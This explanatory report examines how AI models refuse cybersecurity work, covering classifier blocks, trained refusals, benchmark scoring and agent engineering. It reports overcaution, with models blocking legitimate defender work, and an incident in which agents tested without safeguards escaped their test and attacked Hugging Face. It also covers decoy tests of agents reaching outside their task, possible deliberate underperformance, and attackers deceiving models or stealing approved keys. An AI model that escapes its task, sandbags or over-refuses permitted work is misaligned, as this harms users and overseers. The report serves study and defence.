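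GTG-1002 got help by making harmful work look legitimate. The reverse happened in the Hugging Face case, where safeguards treated a defender as an attacker. A model that readily accepted a user's account of the work would have served Hugging Face better but been easier for GTG-1002 to deceive. GTG-1002's campaign came before Anthropic began using probes for cybersecurity in February 2026, so it doesn't show whether the current classifiers would have stopped it.

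A state-sponsored group used a hosted American model for real attacks although it could have run an open-weight one, which counts against part of Becker's argument. Becker may still be right that attackers would not send a valuable unpublished exploit to Anthropic, but much of an intrusion involves nothing that secret. Cisco Talos says that after the frontier companies banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved to self-hosted models. If so, the bans changed what attackers did, though Talos doesn't say how much they lost by moving.

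Public complaints also overrepresent wrongful refusals compared with cases where a model should have refused but didn't. A defender who is blocked sees an error and can post a screenshot within minutes, while the victim of an attack may never learn that the intruder used an AI model. Usually only the developer has the records to show it.

AI developers can rely less on a user's claims by checking identities, but a thief can steal an approved account. On 17 October 2026, OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, announced that attackers had broken into one of its older systems. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) explains that some users of Console, OpenCode's online platform, store the API keys for their AI services there. Developers soon reported charges they had not authorised. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) lists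 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Gemini among the services whose keys the breach may have exposed.

OpenCode connected the theft to a large distillation attack, but sceptics considered the link unproven. A stolen key gives its holder the same access as the real customer, so a key stolen from an approved security team could give the thief access to a model with relaxed cyber safeguards. This risk helps to explain why Anthropic requires organisations that apply for Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days.

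Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told AsiaOne that US companies should not simply remove their guardrails. He recommended replacing uniform refusals with "controlled capability allocation", which is roughly what verified access is meant to do. Hugging Face took a similar position in its disclosure, writing that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. Its co-founder Clement Delangue went further on X and called for defenders everywhere to have more powerful models without restrictions.

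### The move to open-weight models

Many practitioners warn that refusals are pushing defenders towards open models, which they can download and use without a supplier's approval. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, says that American companies' policies drive law-abiding professionals to Chinese open models such as the GLM family.

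The same article reports complaints that, even after verification, a user can get a full answer, a reduced one or a refusal to the same request on different days. Trained refusals could explain this, since they can be expected to vary in this way and approval at Anthropic mainly relaxes the classifiers. But an updated classifier could also change the result from one day to the next, so the complaints alone are not enough to identify the cause.

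Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explains why a reduced answer may not be enough. An attacker may be unable to reach a suspected flaw, or the flaw may exist only in a rare configuration, so a tester can hardly confirm that it is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. The tester needs the attack again later to check that the patch works. A safe completion that describes the flaw and suggests a fix leaves out how to reproduce it.

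Some teams run their own models for reasons other than refusals. Paolo Stagno is chief technology officer of Crowdfense, which buys exploits for undisclosed flaws. He says his colleagues use frontier cloud models mainly for reverse engineering and keep vulnerability research and exploit development on local machines, so that the material stays under their control. An unpublished flaw can be worth millions of dollars, and a leak would let criminals use it before a patch exists.

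Cisco Talos describes four ways for a security team to keep the final say over what its AI will do:

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Run a model on the team's own hardware | Full control of the model and its rules | Processors can take months to obtain, and the team needs specialist staff |
| Run a chosen model on servers that another company manages | Similar control with less to maintain | Private capacity is scarce, and shared servers may bring filters back |
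| Use a cloud model and send refused requests to the team's own model | The best cloud models for most work | The two models may interpret the same request differently |
| Share a model with other organisations in the same industry | Shared costs, with rules set by defenders | Members have to agree on the rules, and all may need the model at once |

The third option is probably the most attractive for a team that rarely gets refusals, but it works only if the software can detect them. The software can detect a block that comes with a clear status, but it would treat a partial answer as a success and pass it to the analyst without trying the second model.

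Open-weight models can also refuse. Running one privately removes the provider's classifier but not any refusals the model learned in training. Llama 3.3 70B refused some of the requests from the student defence competition. GLM-5.2 analysed one attack for Hugging Face, but it might not help with every security task, and other open models might not do as well.

Some people remove the trained refusals too. Stokel-Walker (2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*) counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safety training. Many may be too weak to help with a serious attack. But George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, warned in November that open-weight models were nearly as good as frontier ones and available to anyone, whatever their intentions.

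Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, uses the same fact to argue against tight restrictions. He told AsiaOne that restricting defenders while attackers have capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage, and that the gap will grow as open models improve. His argument is strongest where an open model can already do the task. For tasks that only the best frontier models can do, a refusal still denies attackers help they can't easily get elsewhere.

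### Many reports, few cases

There are fewer incidents than articles on this subject. Fortune, AsiaOne, Antipov and Talos all discuss the same break-in at Hugging Face, and much of the published criticism of Fable 5 comes from one news story that other sites repeated or translated. Cloudflare's account is separate from both, but it is based on two examples.

These reports show that certain mistakes happen, and sometimes what triggers them, but they can't be used to calculate a refusal rate because none includes the total number of requests people sent. Fifty angry posts could come from a system that refuses half of all security requests or from one that refuses one in ten thousand. People who got the help they wanted had little reason to write about it.

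Most of the organisations involved also have something to sell. Hugging Face hosts open models, and four days after its disclosure its site carried *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide urging security teams to run one themselves. Cisco and Cloudflare sell security products, and Cloudflare says its products apply the defensive principles it recommends. Anthropic and OpenAI want customers and governments to believe their safeguards are effective and tolerable. These interests don't make the accounts false. Hugging Face's engineers, for instance, had no obvious reason to invent a blocked request during an emergency, though the company did have a reason to publicise it.

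Cisco Talos advises security teams to start by measuring how often their models refuse. This count would be much more informative if teams also recorded the total number of requests, the model that answered and any status code returned. With these records, Hugging Face could have said which of its requests a classifier stopped and which a model declined.

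## Refusals in tests of cyber capability

Organisations that test models for hacking skill need the same kind of records. They reduce hundreds of tasks to one score, and when a classifier blocks a task, they can count it as a failure, count another model's success on it, or leave it out. Readers who see only the score can't tell which happened.

People also use the scores to answer two different questions. A government worried about a new model wants to know what the model can do, while a security team choosing a supplier wants to know what the finished service will do for its own account, refusals included. One test can be enough for both questions if the model refuses nothing, but the answers differ widely for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which refuse a lot of security work.

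### How blocks change a score

Suppose that a classifier blocks a share *b* of the tasks in a test. The model solves a share *p* of the remaining tasks, and a fallback model solves a share *q* of the blocked ones. The score is then:

*score = (1 − b)p + bq*

If the classifier blocks 30% of the tasks and the model solves 60% of the others, the tester can report three quite different results:

| What the tester does with blocked tasks | Score | What the score describes |
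|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (*q* = 0) | 42% | The service without fallback |
| Gives them to a fallback model that solves 40% of them | 54% | The service with fallback |
| Leaves them out | 60% | The model's ability, if the blocked tasks were no harder or easier than the rest |

A reader who knows that the model scored 42% and that 30% of the tasks were blocked can at least set limits on its ability. Its ability across the whole test is 42% if it would have failed every blocked task, and 72% if it would have solved them all. The reader can't calculate the upper limit without knowing the share of blocked tasks.

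The 60% figure can mislead because blocked tasks are seldom a random sample. Developers try to make their classifiers block work such as exploit development and allow log analysis. If the exploit tasks are also the harder ones, and the model would have solved only 30% of them, it would have solved 51% of all the tasks.

The scoring method also affects rankings. Another model that refuses nothing and solves half the tasks ranks above this one if blocks count as failures, and below it under either of the other methods.

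Trained refusals are harder to account for in the formula because the tester has to notice them first. If a model declines in its own words or gives only a partial answer, simple scoring software records a failure. The refusal then lowers *p* and makes the model look less skilled, while *b* stays the same.

### Scoring Fable 5

Independent testers had to choose between these methods in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article written while the model was suspended, reports that testers who used the API could choose whether to turn on fallback, while Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

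Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, kept fallback on and published blended scores. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and took first place with a score of 64.9. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional office work, it fell back on only 2% of tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Neither rate can be used to predict results on a security test, since Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

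A fallback rate of 8% probably had little effect on the overall result. If Fable 5 would have solved ten percentage points more of the flagged tasks than Opus 4.8 did, the blended score would be about 0.8 points too low. This figure is rough because the index gives its component tests different weights. A chart in the article shows a fallback rate of 100% on a benchmark called ProgramBench, so a blended "Fable 5" score there would be entirely Opus 4.8's.

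Vals AI published two sets of results for Fable 5, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The model's score on the overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

The two GPQA scores differ by 37.6 percentage points. This gap is the *bq* of the formula, the share of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5 refused them. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It can't have refused more than 44.4%, because it answered 55.56% correctly by itself. So it got at least 89% of the questions it attempted right. The score of 55.56% is accurate for a programmer who uses the API without fallback, but it badly understates how much science the model knows.

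Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks with checkable results, separated the tasks that Fable 5 finished alone from those in which Opus 4.8 stepped in.

| | Tasks Fable 5 finished alone | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (with fallback where flagged) | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 24.0% |

GPT-5.5 did about as well on the tasks that Fable 5 had finished alone as it did on the full set. The flagged tasks were therefore probably of ordinary difficulty, and 22.8% is a reasonable estimate of Fable 5's ability on the whole test. Any tester can easily make this comparison, as long as the second model rarely refuses.

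The published combined score of 22.0% doesn't match the other figures in the account. Fable 5 reportedly refused about 35% of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks it received, which would give a combined score of about 21.0%. For the score to reach 22.0%, only about 15% of tasks could have gone to Opus 4.8. Perhaps the testers counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

A model's score can also be missing for reasons unrelated to refusals. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to test Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. The foundation didn't want to hand over its secret questions.

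*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* argues that neither a score with the classifiers nor one without them can settle how good the model is. The public can't use the model without the classifiers, so a score without them doesn't describe the available product. A score with them can go out of date, because Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time. The second point has held up well, since Anthropic had changed Fable 5's classifiers twice by the end of August, and the June results for science questions may therefore have been out of date by September. The first point is true but matters only to someone choosing a product. A government assessing the danger of the underlying model needs the score without classifiers.

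Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, software retries any request that fails up to 30 times, and staff review those that still fail. If every available API blocks a question, the model's score may fall, but the company calls this effect "not material". That is plausible for a general index with no dedicated security test, though Fable 5 could have lost several points if its fallbacks had counted as failures.

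Retries may also affect OpenAI's and Anthropic's blocks differently. Software that retries after an error will resend a request that OpenAI rejected with an error code. Anthropic returns a block as a successful response, so the same software would accept the empty reply as final unless it also checked the stop reason.

### Leaving out the models that refuse

BB Arena, a small independent project, excludes models from its ranking if they refuse too often. *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* describes the project's test, in which each model works as an agent against 100 deliberately vulnerable websites and web services, called labs. The agent gets no source code or hints. Each lab has four stages, from the first break to a complete attack chain, and the agent has to prove all four. A stage counts only if the lab's checker detected the action and the agent's record contains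 the matching proof, so a model can't score by falsely claiming success.

By 25 November 2026, the project had tested 31 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. It left 11 unranked because safety refusals had stopped each of them in more than 10 of the 100 labs. Of the other 20, GPT-5.6 Sol had one refusal and the rest had none.

The rule keeps misleadingly low scores out of the table, but it makes the table a poor guide to which models are most skilled at hacking. Claude Opus 5 leads with 22 labs solved, followed by Grok 4.6 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each. No Fable or Astra model appears in the ranking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, finds a clear gap between open-weight models and the leaders, but a reader of the table could easily conclude that they had caught up.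 Barry's analysis also puts GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. In BB Arena, GLM-5.3 solved only 8 labs, far fewer than DeepSeek's model, so the two tests must also be measuring somewhat different skills.

Opus 5's total of zero refusals is surprising because Anthropic's safeguards for that model are supposed to block penetration testing and exploit development on ordinary accounts, and BB Arena's labs require both. The project's chart has a label for configurations with verified cyber access, so Opus 5 may have run on an approved account. If so, its score applies to vetted testers, and ordinary customers who tried the same labs might mostly be blocked.

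BB Arena's rule depends on refusals that visibly stop the work, so it would miss an agent that carries on but tries less hard, or one that reports a flaw without exploiting it. GPT-6 Sol, which had no recorded refusals, might look like an example. It solved 5 labs, compared with 12 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and used only about a third as much text. It spent an average of 5.9 minutes on each lab, while most of the ranked models spent more than 20.

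A model can also stop early because it has run out of ideas or because its developer trained it to be economical. The results by stage don't show whether GPT-6 Sol held back from the final steps of an attack or was just worse at this work. If it had held back, it should have proved many early stages and completed few labs. It proved 88 stages and completed 5 labs, but MiMo V2.6 Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, had almost the same pattern, with 86 stages and 6 labs.

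Testers could collect better evidence by giving the agent a formal way to quit. Artificial Analysis does this in one of its office-work tests, where the agent has a tool for abandoning a task and must give a brief reason. A security test could do the same and sort the reasons into inability and refusal. A model's stated reason may be wrong, but it is more informative than a failure with no explanation.

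BB Arena's cut-off of 10 labs also limits how far refusals can distort a ranked score. A model that solved 20 labs and refused in 10 could be capable of solving anywhere from 20 to 30. Since the ranked models refused almost nothing, chance is a larger problem. Each model gets one attempt at a lab and one retry, so a lead of 22 to 21 is very weak evidence that one model is better.

### Showing blocks beside successes

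In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Cyber Index, which charts safety blocks next to successes so that readers can allow for refusals themselves. For instance, if a model succeeded on 50% of tasks and safeguards blocked another 20%, its success rate without safeguards would be between 50% and 70%, assuming no fallback model had done any of the work.

The index combines three tests of defensive work on source code:

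| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| CWE-Bench-AA | Find a flaw in a real open-source project, given a description of the area of concern, and patch it without breaking anything (120 tasks) |
| DeepsecBench-AA | Find flaws that expert reviewers have already confirmed |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Find, reproduce and patch memory errors in C and C++ programs (131 tasks) |

None of these tests requires a working exploit, so the blocks measure almost directly how much safeguards hinder defenders. A test full of attack exercises can't measure that. Leaving out exploits also makes the index a weak test of the most dangerous skills. The index also favours models whose developers are lenient about source code. Opus 5, for example, would be blocked much more often on a benchmark built on compiled programs.

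Artificial Analysis plans to add incident response tasks, the kind of work Hugging Face couldn't use commercial models for in July. The number of blocks will probably depend on how much real attack code the tasks contain.

Small differences in what a test requires can matter as much. In Vals AI's CyberBench benchmark, a model must write a proof of concept that reproduces a crash and then patch the flaw. In OpenAI's tests, Daybreak Blue made GPT-5.6 Sol far more likely to complete a proof of concept. The effect on CyberBench would probably be smaller, because reproducing a crash is milder than many of the exploits in those tests. But a tester who didn't record the account type could still mistake a change in access for a change in the model's skill.

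### Testing with the safeguards off

The simplest way to test only what a model can do is to remove the blocks. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model has to plan and carry out an attack by itself. The institute designed it as the network of a company with sound defences and, unlike in earlier ranges, didn't plant a weak route for the model to find.

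Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Refusals usually make scores uncertain, but they cause almost no uncertainty in these results because they can only lower a score, and the Astra models' scores were already the highest possible. Some statistical doubt remains, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

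The abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models ran "with cyber safeguards disabled". Thesis9 takes this to mean that neither safety training nor filters restricted the models. Safety training is part of a model's weights, so an operator can't switch it off like a filter. If Thesis9 is right, OpenAI must have supplied versions it had trained to refuse less, or found some other way to get the models to comply.

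Indirect evidence supports that reading. Even with Daybreak Blue, GPT-6 Astra completed almost none of OpenAI's "advanced" cyber requests. A model that refused so much would be very unlikely to break into a network in all 11 attempts. Either the institute had a version that refused less, or Astra's training makes it less likely to refuse in a simulated company than in response to a typed request.

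GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. The institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more text or different prompts. Trained refusals may also have caused the failures, because Sol was no more willing than Astra to handle the advanced requests. But if the institute treated all three models alike, whatever kept the Astra models from refusing probably worked for Sol too, and the models' results differ mostly because of skill. The transcripts of Sol's runs would show whether it got stuck or refused.

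The institute warns that its results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where their safeguards are on. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards after the institute's pre-release tests. The difference could be very large, because on a standard account GPT-6 Astra seldom completes even a proof-of-concept exploit, and an attack on a whole network needs many such steps.

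The test also had limitations unrelated to refusals. Nobody was monitoring the network or trying to stop the intruder, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The institute nevertheless calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling".

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Organisations have reason to prepare even though ordinary users can't obtain this skill, because thieves can steal approved accounts, safeguards can fail, and other developers catch up. Barry estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, an open-weight model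 with GPT-6 Astra's skills and no classifier in front of it could appear in the spring of 2027.

### What stays on when the classifiers are off

Developers run similar tests before a release to decide how much protection a model needs. Underestimating a model's abilities is more dangerous here than overestimating them, because a company that mistook refusals for inability might release a model with strong hacking abilities under weak safeguards.

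OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company decided that GPT-6 Astra belonged in the highest risk category of its safety framework. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

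OpenAI notes that these results reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default service. The model therefore had its trained refusals but not its usual outer guardrails. At the same access level, Astra completed almost none of the advanced requests. Differences between the tasks probably explain the contrast, since ExploitBench resembles the proof-of-concept requests, most of which Astra completed.

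As Cloudflare found with Mythos Preview, turning off the classifiers doesn't guarantee that a model will do its best on every task. For advanced tasks, a permissive variant such as GPT-5.6-Cyber is a better test subject, although extra training may have changed its skills as well as its willingness to do them.

OpenAI ran some of its tests with the safeguards in "observation-only mode", in which the classifiers recorded what they would have stopped without interrupting the model. A tester can then calculate from a single run both what the model can do and what a customer would have received. Outside testers would benefit most from this mode, but they can't set it up without the developer's help.

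Running a model without safeguards is also risky. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of this kind and attacked Hugging Face. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the incident. It has since built a test with decoy targets around the assigned task, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when the task was very hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

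The classifiers that make a capability score unreliable may therefore also keep the model from acting outside the test environment. Testers who remove them need to strictly isolate the model instead. The AI Security Institute cut off internet access throughout its runs on Zero Energy.

OpenAI has since added monitors to Astra that stop an agent from doing things its user never authorised. They can affect long tasks that have little to do with security. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task stops. A benchmark that runs through the API could wrongly record the stopped task as a failure or a cyber block.

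### Tests of refusal itself

Some tests measure refusals directly instead of trying to remove their effect. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one in December, the Safety Index, which combines five sets of requests. It gives a model credit for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type, so a model can't get a top score by refusing everything. Refusing harmful requests carries more weight. For example, in an average that counted those refusals twice, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 90, while a model that refused 80% and answered 95% would score 85.

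The index tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever classifiers those services use, and runs open-weight models locally without classifiers. A proprietary model's score therefore reflects both its training and any classifiers, while an open-weight model's score reflects its training alone. Artificial Analysis wants to simulate what a motivated person could do with each model. The arrangement is fair for that purpose because anyone can run an open-weight model without a classifier, but customers can't remove OpenAI's.

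A developer with a strict classifier, though, could get a high score for a model that rarely refuses by itself, so the scores are not a ranking of how well companies train their models. A business that puts its own filter in front of an open-weight model could also get much safer behaviour than the index suggests.

Artificial Analysis deliberately began its index with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Security professionals mostly argue about requests that do have one. A model's score on the index therefore doesn't show whether it will help defenders with legitimate work, such as testing their own company's servers.

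Developers also test how well refusals hold up when someone tries to get around them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in one such set of cyber tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose these requests because they are hard to refuse reliably, so the remaining 8.5% isn't the share of ordinary harmful requests that Astra would answer. The figure relates instead to what a skilled and persistent attacker might get from the public service, which can be much more than an honest user gets, since an honest user will usually give up after a refusal.

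Few published tests separate the model's refusals from the service's. The clearest example, like RefusalBench, comes from biology. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* gave agents both routine research tasks and invented threats, and recorded whether the API or the model refused. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the threats. In most combinations of model and agent software, the API refused more often than the model did. With GPT-5.5, for example, the API refused 40% of routine tasks.

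A 40% block rate would make a capability score almost useless. If blocks counted as failures, a model that scored 30% could have a true ability anywhere from 30% to 70%. Security tests may have lower or higher block rates, but LatchBio's method would work just as well for them.

OpenAI tightens its safeguards for accounts that it considers risky, so even a careful count of refusals may apply only to the account used for the test. A security benchmark sends hundreds of requests that look like attacks, and the early ones could make the service stricter about the later ones. The model would then seem to get worse during the test. Sending the tasks in random order would keep this from biasing the comparison between types of task, and repeating a few of the first requests at the end would show whether the service had become stricter.

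## What the source of a refusal means for building security agents

Like a benchmark run, a security agent in daily use sends hundreds of requests about flaws and attacks from one account. A refusal may stop the agent from finishing a long job, and someone reading its report may mistake unexamined code for safe code. The risk is smaller in a chat, where the user loses only one answer and can see the refusal.

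### How small risks add up

Suppose that every step of a task has the same chance *p* of a block, whatever happens at the other steps. The chance that a task of *n* steps finishes without a block is:

*P* = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance of a block at each step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | below 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A block rate that a chat user would hardly notice can therefore stop most long tasks. Running many agents at once makes a block even more likely. Cloudflare typically had about fifty agents looking for flaws at once, each assigned one kind of attack and one part of the code. Its model had no classifier, but if fifty agents each took 100 steps behind a classifier that blocked 0.1% of steps, the chance of finishing without a block would be below 1%. Dividing the work this way does limit the loss, since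 a block on one narrow search leaves the others running.

In practice, one block can make later blocks more likely. Flagged text stays in the conversation, and Anthropic warns that an application that continues the conversation anyway will keep getting refusals. OpenAI's extra checks on an account can carry over between Codex and ChatGPT, and new risky-looking requests can prolong them. The chance of a block also varies by step. Opening a list of recent changes is much less likely to cause one than reproducing a crash.

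This clustering reduces the number of tasks that are interrupted. Suppose that agents work on 1,000 tasks of 100 steps each, and that classifiers block 1% of the 100,000 requests. If the 1,000 blocks fall independently, about 630 tasks will have at least one. If they come in clusters of 20, only 50 tasks will. An operator therefore needs to count interrupted tasks as well as blocked requests.

Clustering also makes automatic retries a poor response. Anthropic says resending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal, and at OpenAI repeated requests could prolong the extra checks. An agent should have a firm limit on retries, after which it stops and reports the problem.

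### What the agent receives

An agent's software has to recognise three quite different signals:

| What happened | Anthropic's API | OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocked the request | A successful response with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" | An error with the code cyber_policy, sometimes partway through an answer |
| Another model answered | The name of the model that answered, plus a marker on the turn when the switch happened | On some products, a message about the rerouting |
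| The model itself declined | Normally, ordinary text | Ordinary text |

The OpenAI error can mean that access has been temporarily suspended or, for organisations whose data OpenAI doesn't keep, that a single request was blocked. Software that treats the error as a single blocked request may keep sending work to a suspended account. OpenAI refers to a seven-day period for these suspensions and lets customers appeal before it ends.

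If a company serves many people through one OpenAI account and doesn't attach a separate identifier to each person's requests, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation because of one person's activity. With identifiers, OpenAI can limit the suspension to that person, after warnings and a human review.

Some blocks look like technical faults. OpenAI may delay an answer while it runs a check and, if the check fails, send no text. An agent that waits only a few seconds could record this as a network problem. Anthropic's batch service, which processes many requests together, can lead to the opposite mistake because it marks a refused item as "succeeded". A company that submits thousands of files and counts only errors may list the refused files as having no flaws.

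A trained refusal is harder for software to recognise because the response has the same status as an ordinary answer. If the model declines to build an exploit but offers a defensive checking tool, as in a sample from OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an agent might build the tool and mark the job as done.

### When another model takes over

A fallback model keeps an agent running but may have less information about the job than the model it replaces. Suppose a classifier stops Fable 5 while it is explaining a flaw after reading forty files. If the application streams the answer, the fallback model continues from the visible text alone. It doesn't get Fable 5's private reasoning, which may have ruled out other explanations, so it may repeat that work or treat a tentative idea as settled. If the application waits for complete answers, the fallback model restarts the interrupted answer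 without seeing any of it.

Actions left unfinished when one model hands over to another are a further problem. Anthropic tells developers to remove some of the first model's tool requests before sending the conversation back. If the application has already run one of those commands, the later conversation may not show it. In that case, the operator's own log is the only reliable record of what the agent did.

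The switch to a fallback model after a refusal may not be permanent. Anthropic keeps a record of which model took over for about an hour, but doesn't guarantee that later requests will go to it, so one audit can pass from a stronger model to a weaker one and back. The fallback setting also doesn't carry over to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts from inside a tool, so a subagent can stop while the main agent continues. If the fallback model is overloaded, the agent receives the original refusal.

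Developers can let Anthropic choose the replacement model or name up to three permitted models. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted replacements for Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. Teams that name a model can test it on their own work beforehand. Turning fallback off and having a person decide what to do next may be safer for tasks where a missed flaw would have serious consequences.

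When an extra check slows down a request in Codex, the user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI says this control never switches models without telling the user, but when an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to choose.

### What to record

For each step, an operator should keep the model requested, the model that answered, the stop reason or error, any category, the time and the request ID. The log also needs the account and access level in use, because either can change the result. These records, together with the agent's tool activity, separate outcomes that a simple pass-or-fail count would combine:

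| Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Classifier block | A refusal status or policy error |
| Trained refusal | A normal finish, with text that declines the task or replaces it with a milder one |
| Failed attempt | Tool records showing that the agent tried the task and didn't reach the goal |
| Fallback answer | A different model's name on the response |
| Stop by the operator's own controls | A decision by a human reviewer or the permission system |

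Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* notes that the stop reason appears on both successful and failed results, so software should check it in both cases. Because Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about whether a model's own refusal can have the same stop reason as a block, the log should also record the category.

Anthropic recommends recording one event for every refusal and another for every answer from a fallback model, and setting an alert for when the two counts differ. If an agent has 40 refusals and 37 fallback answers in a night, at least three refusals went unanswered. The alert won't catch a refusal that arrived as ordinary text, so a person or another model has to read a sample of the replies. Searching for stock phrases isn't enough, as the false alarms in the student-competition study suggest.

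A partial refusal can look almost identical to a failed attempt. An agent might run two commands, find a plausible flaw and write a cautious summary without trying to confirm the flaw. The operator can make the two harder to confuse by requiring evidence for every finished task, such as a test that crashes the unpatched version of a program but not the patched one. Without that evidence, the operator should mark the result "unconfirmed", whatever the agent claims in its summary.

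Cloudflare's agents flag areas that they touched but didn't examine thoroughly, and the system puts those areas back in the queue. Cloudflare designed this to improve coverage, not to handle refusals, but flagging refused areas the same way would keep a refused search from passing as a clean result. A refused area should go to a person before it goes back to the same model.

### Matching the remedy to the source

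Once the log shows what stopped the agent, the operator can choose a remedy that has some chance of working.

| Source | What can help | What can't |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | A clear and truthful scope, a permissive variant for approved users, or a person | An approval that changes only the classifiers |
| Classifier block | Verified access, a false-positive report, a documented fallback, or a person | An instruction telling the model that the work is allowed |
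| The application's system prompt | A change by the application's owner | Approval from the model's developer |
| A ban that applies to every customer | A person, if the work is lawful and authorised | Verified access or an appeal based on good intentions |

A truthful scope should state which systems the agent may examine, which actions it may take, when it may take them and who gave permission. Researchers disagree about whether stating authorisation makes models more or less likely to refuse, but the scope is still worth writing because the operator can check the agent's actions against it.

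OpenAI advises developers to compare each sensitive action with the approved scope before the agent carries it out. The application should deny unauthorised actions and pause ambiguous ones for a person to approve. If the reviewer is unavailable, the action should not go ahead. The operator's own review can therefore also stop an agent halfway through a job, and the log needs to record when it does, or the team may complain to OpenAI about a limit the team set itself.

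Verified access can reduce classifier blocks, but approval alone may change nothing. At OpenAI, an administrator has to enable it for the right users or project, and it must also be on for the request. Coverage also varies by model. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI offered reduced refusals under Daybreak Blue on GPT-6 Sol, but kept the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra unless the organisation had Daybreak Red. A team with only Daybreak Blue could therefore get more refusals after upgrading to a newer model.

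OpenAI's September figures for GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue no longer apply to most teams. By the end of November, Daybreak Blue reduced refusals on Astra only inside organisations that also had approval for Daybreak Red.

A permissive variant addresses refusals that come from training, but fewer people can get one. OpenAI no longer accepts individual applications for Daybreak Red, although some individuals have access as exceptions. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval, even within Daybreak Red. OpenAI will also remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, so a team that built an agent around that model has to choose a replacement and retest the agent.

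False-positive reports are most useful when a safeguard repeatedly blocks work that the rules clearly allow. In a September letter, Anthropic (2026) offered a customer a form for reporting a block so that its staff could review it and use the feedback to refine the safeguards. A report can't help with work that Anthropic bans for everyone, such as writing ransomware.

OpenAI asks for the exact message, model, product, time and request ID, and a short, redacted description of the task. It tells customers not to send secrets, private keys or exploit targets. An operator who keeps good logs can gather these details in minutes, though the review may come too late for the job in progress. Clicking the thumbs-down button won't immediately lift OpenAI's account-level checks.

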